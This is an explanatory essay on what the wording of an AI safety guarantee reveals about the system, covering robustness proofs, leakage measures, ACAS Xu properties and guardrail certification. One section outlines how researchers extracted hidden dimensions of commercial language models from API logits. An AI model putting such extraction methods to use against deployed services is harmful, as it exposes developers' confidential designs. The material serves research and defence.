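# What the statement and assumptions of an AI safety proof reveal about the system

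## What does a safety guarantee contain besides its conclusion?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim, supported by a proof or a statistical bound, that the system has a stated property under stated premises. Engineers have offered comparable assurances for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants for decades. The practice is newer for neural networks, the programs behind most of today's AI. Researchers have run a yearly contest for tools that prove properties of these networks since 2020. Developers of the largest models still rely mainly on tests and written argument.

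A developer can publish a guarantee and keep nearly everything else private: the weights (the learned numbers that fix how a network behaves), the architecture, the training data, even the proof. The wording of the guarantee has to go out, though, and it describes something. A reader who never sees the weights may learn from it what kind of system this is, how large it is, how its makers trained it or what it can do. A very small guarantee is enough to show where that information sits:

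> This classifier gives the same answer for every input within distance 0.1 of these 100 inputs.

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into classes. Suppose this one sorts small grey images of handwritten digits into the ten classes 0 to 9. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, use nearly the same case to explain the terms of the yearly contest. Their example is one classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 100 images and a distance for each. The conclusion of the guarantee is only "gives the same answer". The other words specify which system gives that answer, for which inputs, and under what conditions. A usable guarantee needs more than this sentence contains.

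### From "this classifier" to the certificate

"This classifier" is the *system description*, which has to pick out the one object that the claim is about. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard language for such claims, in which a query consists of a version number, a declaration of the network and a list of assertions. The declaration gives every input and output a name, a numeric type and a shape (for the digits, a 28-by-28 input grid and ten output scores). By design, it does not constrain what lies between them. The network, including its weights, is in a separate file. A developer could publish the declaration and keep that file private, but the declaration would not identify the network the proof is about, because countless others fit it too.

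Even people who hold the whole proof can have trouble confirming which system it describes. A defence of formal guarantees, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, quotes a sceptic who asks how anyone knows that the machine in the proof is the machine in front of them. The proposed remedy is cryptographic authentication that ties a certificate to a particular system, which works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

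The *specification* is the precise statement of the property. Here the property is local robustness: every input within a stated distance of a given input receives the same classification. Write $f_k(x)$ for the score that the network gives class $k$ on input $x$; the answer is the class with the highest score. If the answer on $x_0$ is class $c$, the classifier is locally robust at $x_0$ within distance $\varepsilon$ when

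$$f_c(x) > f_k(x) \quad \text{for every } k \neq c \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The example asserts this at 100 points with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The subscript $p$ selects the measure of distance. With $p = \infty$, no single pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. With $p = 2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed $\varepsilon$. Changing all 784 pixels of an image by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 on the first measure and 2.8 on the second. The brightness scale matters too, since a change of 0.1 is large on a scale from 0 to 1 and invisible on a scale from 0 to 255. The formula also doesn't require the answer to be right, so a classifier that answers "3" to every image counts as perfectly robust.

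"Within distance 0.1" also implies a *threat model*, the premises about who or what might cause harm, and with what access, skill and resources. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Here the adversary wants a different answer and, if the measure is $p = \infty$, can change each pixel by at most 0.1. This threat model excludes flipping bits in the stored weights, corrupting the data pipeline and planting a backdoor in the model. Carlini and colleagues insist on stating the threat model because a claim without one is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, depending on which attacks one counts. The adversary's knowledge matters less in this example because the proof covers every image in the region, including the one that a perfectly informed attacker would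 choose.

A guarantee also depends on premises that its statement leaves out. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which a running system can differ from the one a proof describes. Verification tools typically work on an exported copy of the network, and the export can lose behaviour. Most tools assume exact real arithmetic, but hardware rounds, and researchers have used rounding error to refute robustness claims. A proof may also assume one way of padding the edges of an image when the deployed program uses another, in which case the proof is valid but does not cover the computation the program performs. Each of these premises describes the deployment's number format, software or preprocessing. People often leave them unstated. Roy and colleagues remark that practitioners sometimes fail to record even which versions of the file format and query language they used.

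The *bound* is the quantitative part, here 0.1 and 100 inputs out of 100. George and colleagues give a real example. Their classifier reads 8-by-8 images of digits and classifies 349 of 360 test images correctly. At distance 0.02, it passes a machine-checked robustness test on 318 of the 360.

What the checker inspects is the *certificate*, such as a proof file or a table of bounds. Verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, and proving them free of bugs is usually out of reach. A certificate shifts the trust to a much simpler program that only checks, which is the case for it in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). George and colleagues write the rule as

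$$\text{checkCert}(G, \Phi, C) = \text{true} \;\Longrightarrow\; \Phi([\![G]\!]),$$

where $G$ is the network, $\Phi$ the property, $C$ the certificate and $[\![G]\!]$ the function that the network computes. Anyone who wants to run this check needs all three. Handing over $C$ is a large disclosure in itself: in one format that George and colleagues support, it holds a range of possible values for the neurons in each layer, so a reader of the file can count them.

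### How a verifier reaches the conclusion

Many verifiers propagate bounds, because a region contains far too many images to try one by one. They start from the range of values each pixel may take, work out the range for each neuron in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output. There they compare the lowest possible score of the original class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the original class's lowest score is higher than all the others, every image in the region gets the same answer. *FAME* (2026) illustrates this comparison for a handwritten 7 at distance 0.05, with the digit 1 as a rival class. The computed ranges may be wider than the true ones, but they must include every value that can occur. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this condition as the test of soundness.

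*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a verifier as returning one of three answers: proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. Wide ranges produce many inconclusive answers. George and colleagues ran several methods on the same 30 digit-recognition problems. Plain ranges proved none of them, a method that bounds neurons with linear functions of the input proved 6, and an outside solver that also tunes those linear bounds proved 13. A modest figure in a guarantee may therefore reflect the choice of method as much as any weakness in the system.

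### Proofs, test statistics and safety cases

The digit example is a deductive proof about a network. If its premises are true, its conclusion holds for every case in the region. Other guarantees rest on testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest example. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The word "probably" overstates the evidence, because a car that fails exactly once per million miles on average still has about a 37 percent chance of completing its first million without a failure. Testing is even less likely to reveal rarer failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

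A statistical bound needs information that a proof does not: the number of trials, the conditions from which the testers drew them, and a confidence level. It also needs the premise that those conditions will persist. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, and a million miles of earlier testing would then be evidence about traffic conditions that no longer exist.

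A guarantee can state a probability without being statistical in this sense. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a proof that some subsystem has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding 15°C. That bound is a theorem about a model of the subsystem, not an estimate from a sample. Some methods fall between proof and statistical estimation. One is randomized smoothing, which *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes as adding random noise to a classifier's inputs to yield a probabilistic guarantee that scales to larger networks.

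A safety case is broader. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide it into claims, evidence, and arguments that link the evidence to the claims. They count both formal methods and test results as evidence, so a safety case can contain a proof, a statistical bound or both. Its top claim usually cannot be written as a formula. It may also rely on an inability claim, a premise that the model cannot do some dangerous task even when evaluators try to elicit the ability. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover what a large model can do only after training it, so the evidence tends to come from experiments. Of these documents, a safety case usually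 reveals the most about the system, because so many steps of its argument have to mention some feature of the system or its setting.

Dalrymple and colleagues divide a guarantee differently, into a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which sets out the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof certificate or a bound. A claim that a car will not injure anyone needs a world model, but the digit classifier does not, since its specification concerns only inputs and outputs. The world model includes the threat model and most of the other premises. For an AI tool that translates code between programming languages, it consists of constraints on the program's inputs and limits on what an attacker can do. For a self-driving car, it includes formal models of the vehicle's other components. As Dalrymple and colleagues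 point out, an advantage of world models is that they make the designers' assumptions explicit. The car's world model also puts a partial description of the vehicle into the guarantee.

### Why the statement is harder to hide than the proof

A developer can withhold the proof without changing the claim. An auditor can check the certificate privately and report the result, or a zero-knowledge proof can show a checker that a public statement is true without revealing anything else. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) addresses local robustness with privacy as a goal. With either method, people relying on the result need a statement they can read.

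A guarantee is less informative if the developer leaves out any part of its statement. Without the distance, the claim is only that the answer stays the same within some distance. That is true of practically any neural network at practically any input, because the scores change continuously and a leading class keeps its lead under a small enough change. Without the list of inputs, nobody can tell how the developer chose them. Anyone with the results of George and colleagues could pick 100 of the 318 certified images and report that all 100 were certified. Without the premises, a customer who runs the classifier with coarser arithmetic cannot know whether the proof still applies. Without "this classifier", the claim is only that some network is robust, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a particular one.

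Software can confirm that a proof establishes a given theorem, but somebody still has to read the theorem and judge whether it is the one the buyer or regulator wanted. The reference manual for Lean, the proof assistant TorchLean runs on, advises extra safeguards in high-risk settings, where a malicious proof might compromise how Lean interprets the theorem.

### Who might learn from it

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that parties who distrust each other could agree on a ceiling for the computation used to train a model and verify that a compute cluster stayed below it. The ceiling may be all a regulator wants to verify, but competitors would also learn the upper limit on a rival's training run, which the rival may regard as a trade secret.

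An attacker would look for inputs that a guarantee does not cover. The guarantee in the digit example does not cover a change of 0.2, or a slight rotation of the image, which can change many pixel values by far more than 0.1. Whether knowing these limits is a hazard depends on what else protects the system. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in cryptography that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. They accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A cryptographic key meets both conditions, but an architecture does badly on the first, since replacing it normally means training a new network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires a compelling threat model to grant the attacker at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm,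 and the ability to query the model. By that standard, a robustness claim that fails once attackers learn the architecture is weak even while the architecture is secret. The developer may still have commercial reasons to keep it secret.

Users need narrower information. A bank that reads cheques with the digit classifier, for example, would want to know whether its scans resemble the 100 images and whether it runs the version the proof covers. Regulators and auditors need more information. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check each safety case for completeness. They also propose a registry of the approved versions, so that oversight bodies can compare systems and trace changes.

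The law also requires developers to publish some information. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its practices align with emerging legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models that the company has released. It also applies to some covered models that the company deploys only internally, but only for risks that come from circumventing oversight. An outsider can infer from this scope that OpenAI expects to run covered models internally, but perhaps little more, since other large developers under the same laws might well write something similar.

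## How can one measure how much a published statement reveals?

An outsider learns little from a sentence that every developer would have written anyway. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measures how much an observer learns from what a system reveals. Its researchers study systems that cannot avoid revealing something, such as a statistical database that must publish facts derived from confidential records. *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020), a book-length account of the field, makes precise the intuition that some leaks are small enough to tolerate.

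Applied to a safety guarantee, the theory treats the system as a secret. The reader starts with a *prior*, a probability $\pi_x$ for each system $x$ that the developer might have built. The developer's publication rule is a *channel*, a table with a row for each possible system and a column for each possible statement. The entry $C_{x,y}$ is the probability that a developer with system $x$ would publish statement $y$. A reader who sees $y$ updates the prior by Bayes' rule:

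$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{\pi_x \, C_{x,y}}{\sum_{x'} \pi_{x'} \, C_{x',y}} .$$

If the developer would have published the same statement about every possible system, the statement's probability is equal for each system and cancels out of Bayes' rule, so the reader's prior doesn't change. How much a statement reveals therefore depends on what the developer would have published about a different system.

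### Three measures and their attackers

Several measures express the change from prior to posterior as one number. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, defines the three that matter most here.

*Shannon leakage* is the average drop in entropy. The entropy of the prior, $\sum_x \pi_x \log_2 (1/\pi_x)$, measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. This measure suits an attacker who can keep guessing, because entropy is related to the average number of brute-force guesses needed to find the secret.

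*Min-entropy leakage* measures how much a publication helps an attacker who gets one guess. The best guess is the most probable system, so the chance of success before publication is $V(\pi) = \max_x \pi_x$. After publication, the average chance is $V(\pi, C) = \sum_y \max_x \pi_x C_{x,y}$. The leakage is $\log_2 \left( V(\pi,C)/V(\pi) \right)$, so each bit doubles the attacker's average chance of success.

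*g-leakage* covers attackers with other aims. The attacker chooses an action $w$ and receives a gain $g(w,x)$ if the system turns out to be $x$. Before publication the best choice is worth

$$V_g(\pi) = \max_w \sum_x \pi_x \, g(w,x),$$

and the leakage is again the logarithm of the ratio between the values after and before. Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which only an exact guess earns anything.

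Suppose a reader believes that a system has one of 4 architectures, one of 4 training methods and one of 4 scale bands, with every combination equally likely. There are then 64 possible systems, or 6 bits of uncertainty. The developer publishes a guarantee that specifies the architecture and the training method. Four systems still fit, one in each scale band, so 2 bits of uncertainty remain and the statement has leaked 4 bits. An attacker who guesses once now has a 1 in 4 chance of identifying the system, up from 1 in 64, and this 16-fold increase also corresponds to 4 bits.

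The two measures differ when the prior is uneven. For the training method alone, suppose the reader gives the usual method a probability of 0.7 and three unusual ones 0.1 each. The entropy is about 1.36 bits, and a statement that names the method removes all of it. But the reader's best guess would already have been right 70 percent of the time, so by min-entropy the statement leaks only $\log_2(1/0.7)$, or about 0.51 bits. If all four methods had been equally likely, both measures would have given 2 bits.

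The gap can be far wider. Suppose one design has a probability of one half, and about a million others ($2^{20}$) share the other half equally. The entropy is 11 bits, the same as for 2,048 equally likely designs, yet the first guess is right half the time. A developer who reported only the 11 bits would greatly overstate how well the secret is protected.

### What a bit is worth

Neither count depends on what the reader wants to do with the information. Suppose an attacker has time to try one of two attacks on an image classifier. The first works only if a filter cleans the images before they reach the network, and the second works only if there is no filter. The two cases are equally likely. A statement that reveals whether there is a filter leaks one bit and raises the attacker's chance of success from 50 to 100 percent. A statement that reveals which of 1,024 equally likely random seeds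 the developer used to shuffle the training data leaks ten bits, but the attacker's chance stays at 50 percent. If leakage is instead measured with a gain function that equals 1 when the chosen attack works and 0 otherwise, the statement about the filter leaks one bit and the statement about the seed leaks none.

A commercial rival would need a different gain function. Suppose the rival wants to know only the scale band, and a guess earns 1 for the right band and 0.5 for a neighbouring one. With four equally likely bands, the best guess earns 0.5 on average. Learning the band doubles this to 1, so the leakage is one bit. This rival gains nothing from the guarantee that leaked 4 bits about architecture and training, provided scale is independent of both. *Posterior vulnerability and leakage* (2020), by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, notes that the right gain function may depend on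 who is defending the secret and which adversary they face.

Real design choices are seldom independent, so readers can infer one from another. Alvim and colleagues recall an example from the debate about statistical databases. Someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can learn his height from a table with data only on Lithuanian women. Similarly, a reader who knows that developers use a particular architecture only for very large systems can learn that a system is very large from the name of its architecture.

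Another problem is that min-entropy leakage can miss evidence about rare facts. In a medical example from Alvim and colleagues, one person in 125 has cancer, and a test comes back positive for 90 percent of those who have it and 7 percent of those who don't. The best single guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. Yet a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8 percent to about 9 percent, which would matter to most patients. With a gain function that makes a correct guess of "cancer" worth 124 times as much as a correct guess of "no cancer", the test leaks about 0.87 bits. A phrase in a guarantee that hints at a rare dangerous capability could likewise have zero min-entropy leakage and still matter a great deal.

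Even with a good gain function, looking only at ratios can mislead. Alvim and colleagues consider a program that reveals one randomly chosen password from a list of 1,000, each 10 bits long. For an attacker who needs the whole list, the chance of success rises from $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$ and remains negligible. For an attacker who needs only one password, it rises from about 0.001 to 1. Both chances grow by a factor of $2^{10}$, so both leaks count as 10 bits. Subtracting the earlier value from the later one separates the two cases. If the gain is in money, the difference is what the leak is worth to the attacker, who can compare it with the cost of getting the information. Differences can also mislead, because a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 seems more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, though both are rises of 0.3. Alvim and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, treating a leak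 as significant only when both the ratio and the difference are large.

### What readers could find out anyway

All these measures compare what the reader knows after publication with a starting point, which has to include the *baseline*, everything the reader could learn without the guarantee. If anyone can already work out the scale band in the 64-system example, only 4 bits of uncertainty remain. A guarantee that names the architecture and the scale then leaks 2 bits beyond the baseline, though it would leak 4 bits to a reader who knew nothing about the system.

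For a language model sold to the public, part of the baseline comes from the model's interface. At each step the model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. It computes the scores by multiplying an internal list of $h$ numbers by its final layer, a large matrix. The number $h$, called the model's hidden dimension or width, is much smaller than the vocabulary, which for GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens. As an outsider collects more lists of scores, the number of lists that are independent of one another therefore stops growing at $h$.

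In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this fact to measure the widths of five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that every width was correct and asked them not to publish those of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, which were still in use.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
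|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The final layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. The width is informative mainly because it tends to rise with the total number of parameters.

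Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, developed a very similar method at the same time and did publish a width for gpt-3.5-turbo, which they measured for under $1,000. Their raw estimate was between 4,600 and 4,650. They took the true width to be 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the estimate up. They then guessed that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, as most known models of that width do, though the total could be much higher if only part of the network runs at a time. Both inferences rely on what is usual in the field, and the first is not very secure, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two. If OpenAI now stated the width in a guarantee, the statement would leak less than it would have before 2024, but it would still reveal whether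 4,096 is correct.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues report in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) that major models no longer allow the queries it used, but that a slower way to get the scores remains. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that in mid-2025 OpenAI's interface still let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see the probability of the most likely one, which is enough to work out the others by repeated queries. Finlayson and colleagues had estimated that a slow method using no probabilities would raise the cost of mapping a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from $512 to $16,384. Carlini and colleagues put the difference between restricted and unrestricted access at about a factor of ten. On either estimate, such restrictions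 make the model's width more expensive to find but do not prevent someone from finding it.

Developers can also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues altered GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, so that it appeared to have a width of 1,024. Boyle and colleagues add noise that depends on the model's internal state and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so an attacker cannot average it away by repeating the prompt. A guarantee that stated the true width of a disguised model would reveal what these methods hide.

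Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the baseline to other features. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found evidence from response times alone that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, is a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most chatbots. This had not been publicly known. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from its recall of obscure facts, which sets a lower limit because storing a given number of facts takes a minimum number of parameters. The study tests 201 models from 27 vendors with 1,400 questions. It reports ranges for the leading closed models and only lower bounds for heavily safety-tuned models, because refusals can hide many of the facts a model has stored. The usual alternative, estimating size from prices and speed, is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

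*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the shape of the outputs can reveal a bottleneck one layer below the final one, which a count of independent lists would miss. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recover scores from interfaces that return only tokens. They tested 11 public models from seven families, so it is unclear how far the result applies to commercial services.

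The baseline for a widely sold model in 2026 may therefore include its rough size, sometimes its width, and perhaps its general type of architecture. A guarantee that repeats these facts saves a reader some money and removes some doubt. A guarantee that mentions an unusual training method or a capability the model lacks probably goes well beyond the baseline. If a developer runs a model only internally, outsiders have no interface to query, so almost anything specific in a guarantee is new to them.

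### When nobody knows the prior

The weak point in these calculations is the prior, which can heavily affect the answer. Nobody has a census of secret AI systems, and the figure of "64 equally likely systems" is invented. If readers were 97 percent sure of the training method, with 1 percent for each of three alternatives, naming it would leak 0.04 bits by min-entropy. If they considered all four methods equally likely, naming it would leak 2 bits. Readers can also be wrong. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone extend min-entropy leakage to attackers whose side information may be inaccurate, misleading or outdated, as most industry gossip about model sizes is. Their measure accounts for the attacker's beliefs, but whoever uses it still has to specify them.

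One reply is to calculate the worst case over all priors, which the literature calls *capacity*. For min-entropy leakage it has a simple formula:

$$\text{min-capacity}(C) = \log_2 \sum_y \max_x C_{x,y} .$$

The most that a statement can leak to a one-guess attacker, under any prior, is the logarithm of the sum of the largest entry in each column of the channel. Equal odds always produce this maximum, so the prior invented for the 64-system example was also the most pessimistic one for such an attacker. That guarantee therefore leaks at most 4 bits by this measure, whatever the prior. The Miracle Theorem, which Alvim and colleagues build on, extends the bound to g-leakage for every prior and every gain function without negative gains, so it also covers readers whose aims nobody has foreseen. Alvim and colleagues prove a similar limit for the Turing kind of leak, in which readers use correlations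 unknown to the publisher.

A publisher can use the formula to limit leakage by counting the possible wordings. No entry in the channel exceeds 1, so a rule with $k$ possible wordings leaks at most $\log_2 k$ bits. A guarantee with a single yes-or-no field can therefore at most double any reader's expected gain. Merging two wordings into one lowers the limit. The limits for separate statements about the same system add up, so two fields with four options each allow sixteen combinations and can leak at most 4 bits in total.

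The bound concerns ratios, but a doubling from 40 to 80 percent does more damage than one from a millionth to two millionths. It is also an average over the statements that the developer might publish. Suppose one of the 64 systems would lead to the wording "exempt from testing" and the other 63 to "tested". Two wordings mean a capacity of one bit, and if the systems are equally likely, the Shannon leakage is only about 0.12 bits. Yet a reader who sees "exempt from testing" learns exactly which system it is and gains all 6 bits. For a guarantee that a developer publishes once, the average may be a poor guide to what a reader learns. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) is part of a line of work on leakage from a single observation.

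The more serious objection is that using capacity removes the need to guess the prior but not the channel, which is what the developer would have published about each of the other systems. Outsiders see only the one published statement. If the developer writes freely, each of the 64 systems could have its own wording. The bound is then 6 bits, the most any statement could reveal about which system it describes, so it rules out nothing. The bound is useful when the developer commits to a short list of permitted wordings before choosing among them, as with a form whose fields and options are fixed by a regulator.

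## What do the words of a specification reveal about architecture?

A specification has to name whatever it constrains. For example, it can constrain an aircraft, the readings its software receives and the advice it gives, the rescaled numbers that enter a neural network, the numbers inside the network, or individual weights. The closer the named things are to the weights, the fewer designs fit the specification, and the more a reader learns about the architecture.

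ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a well-documented example. It tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and advises the drone to keep its course ("clear of conflict") or to turn. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for a prototype built from neural networks and tried to prove them with a new verifier. Their first property concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the drone. The table states this property in five vocabularies. The input-output row uses the published bounds, the encoded speeds come from a calculation below, and the last two rows are illustrations with made-up numbers.

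| Vocabulary | The property | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Effects in the world | The drone does not turn needlessly for a slow, distant aircraft | The system's purpose |
| Inputs and outputs | If the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, the drone's speed at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's at most 60, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | The sensor readings, their units, and a scored list of advisories |
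| Encoded inputs | The same, with a drone speed of at least 0.45, an intruder speed of at most −0.45 and a rescaled distance | How the software prepares its inputs |
| Internal activations | Under those conditions, the 12th of the 50 numbers in the last hidden layer is zero | A hidden layer and its width |
| Individual weights | None of the 50 weights leading to that score exceeds 2 | Limits on learned values |

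ACAS Xu began as a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers worried that this was too large for certified aircraft hardware, so they tried neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. A specification that rules out needless turns could apply to either design, and so could one stated in feet and scores. A specification stated in centred and rescaled inputs suggests a network, because designers commonly transform a network's inputs this way and a lookup table doesn't need this.

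The published bounds contain traces of the encoding even though they are in physical units. Another of the ten properties gives the full range of speeds: 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the drone and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. If the software subtracts the midpoint of each range and divides by its width, the two speed bounds become

$$\frac{1145 - 650}{1100} = 0.45 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{60 - 600}{1200} = -0.45 .$$

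Two such tidy numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence, so whoever chose the bounds probably worked in encoded units and converted them afterwards. The distance does not become tidy in the same way, so it probably has a different centre. If that centre is an average over the training data, it would explain the three decimal places. Documentation from Frama-C, a program-analysis platform, warns users that the input values in its ACAS Xu example differ from the written specification because they come from a benchmark repository. A developer who wanted to remove this trace of the encoding could round the bounds to 56,000, 1,150 and 50. The guarantee would still be true but would cover slightly fewer situations.

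Restating the promise in terms of scores also changed its meaning. Katz and colleagues proved the first property, that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below 1,500, for 41 of the prototype's 45 networks. The proof attempts timed out on the other four. Their second property has the same input conditions and requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score. This property failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tested. At least 31 networks therefore satisfied the first property but still rated "clear of conflict" as the worst choice for some slow, distant intruder. Katz and colleagues accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

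### Reading the design off ten properties

A reader could learn several things about the networks from the ten properties alone. The properties constrain five quantities: the distance, two angles and two speeds. They also name five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right). Where the network should advise "strong right", the formal version requires "strong right" to have the lowest score, so the reader can infer that the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

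That is unusual, because a classifier like the digit reader normally picks the highest score. Picking the lowest suggests that the scores are penalties, and the limit of 1,500 rules out probabilities. A reader might guess that the networks learned to reproduce a table of penalties that another program had computed, though a designer could have flipped the sign for no deep reason. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) confirms the guess. The engineers trained the networks to approximate an optimised score table, and split the table into subtables so that they could train several small networks.

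The reader could work out this split too. Each property lists the networks it applies to. One list reads "all 45 networks", and others identify networks by pairs of indices, such as $N_{4,5}$ and $N_{1,9}$. A full grid of 45 cells with at least four rows and nine columns must be 5 by 9. The property for $N_{2,9}$ includes a previous advisory of "weak left" and the one for $N_{3,3}$ a previous "weak right", so the row stands for the previous advisory. Both properties that apply only to networks in column 9 involve a large vertical separation, so the column is related to height. In the published design, the column is the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, with nine values from 0 to 100 seconds.

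The ten properties give no information about what is inside each network, and would suit a network with two layers or twenty. Katz and colleagues describe each network as having six fully connected hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total (a ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero). The published figures agree with one another. If the six layers are equally wide, each network has about 13,300 weights and biases, and 45 such networks stored as 32-bit numbers take up about 2.4 megabytes.

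### Property files and network files

A verification tool usually reads the property from a file in VNN-LIB, the query language that Roy and colleagues revised, and the network from a separate file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a general format for trained networks. VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for a verification tool, loads one file of each type. The property file supplies five lower bounds, five upper bounds and the constraints on the outputs. The network file supplies everything else, and a single print command displays the number of layers.

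According to Roy and colleagues, the separation is meant to let a tool verify the file that will run in deployment instead of a re-encoded copy. Anyone who receives the ONNX file to repeat a check therefore receives the whole architecture.

Even the name of a network file can be informative. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, gives the example "ACASXU_run2a_3_2_batch_2000.onnx". The 3 and the 2 select a previous advisory of "weak right" and a time of 1 second. "run2a" and "batch_2000" look like labels from a training run, and no proof needs them.

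How much a property file reveals depends on which features of the language its author uses. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allows only one network with one input and one output. People with several networks first merged them into one ONNX file, so the property file did not show how they were arranged. Version 2.0 lets an author declare several networks and refer to values inside them. In an example from Roy and colleagues, a "declare-hidden" line introduces an internal list of 128 numbers and gives its name in the ONNX file, its numeric type and its size, so a reader learns the width of one hidden layer without opening the network file.

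Another keyword, "isomorphic-to", marks two networks that have the same structure but different weights. An author might use it to prove that a network behaves the same way after retraining, or after quantisation, which stores the weights as less precise numbers. The keyword helps the verifier reuse its work, and it also shows that a second version of the network exists. If one network is declared with 32-bit numbers and the other with 16-bit numbers, the 16-bit network is probably a quantised version of the other.

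An author can also hide the number format by declaring every value as "real". The verifier can then ignore rounding, so hiding the format this way weakens the guarantee.

### Guardrail classifiers and regions of harm

A useful specification for software that reads text is hard to write in terms of inputs. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to certify guardrail classifiers, programs that screen a chatbot's conversations for harmful content. An image of a digit still shows the same digit if every pixel changes slightly. Text has no comparable small changes, because swapping one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Nobody has a workable definition of all the prompts that are close in meaning to a given prompt, let alone of all harmful prompts. Propagating bounds through a large Transformer doesn't help either, because the bounds become too wide to be useful.

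Kezins and colleagues therefore wrote the specification in terms of the last hidden state, a list of $d$ numbers that the classifier computes just before its output. Prompts with similar meanings tend to lie close together in this embedding space. The team ran 10,000 prompts labelled toxic through each of three classifiers, trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew $d$-dimensional boxes, called hyper-rectangles, around the resulting points.

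The classifier's last step is $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a rising curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags a prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. In a box with lower bounds $l_i$ and upper bounds $u_i$, the lowest score is $\sigma(z_{\min})$, where

$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i \, l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i \, u_i .$$

The result at this worst corner determines the result for the whole box. All three classifiers failed, with a counterexample at both thresholds the team tried, whether it used a single box or several smaller ones. The single boxes were certain to fail because each contained all 10,000 toxic prompts, and the lowest scores among those prompts were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below the thresholds.

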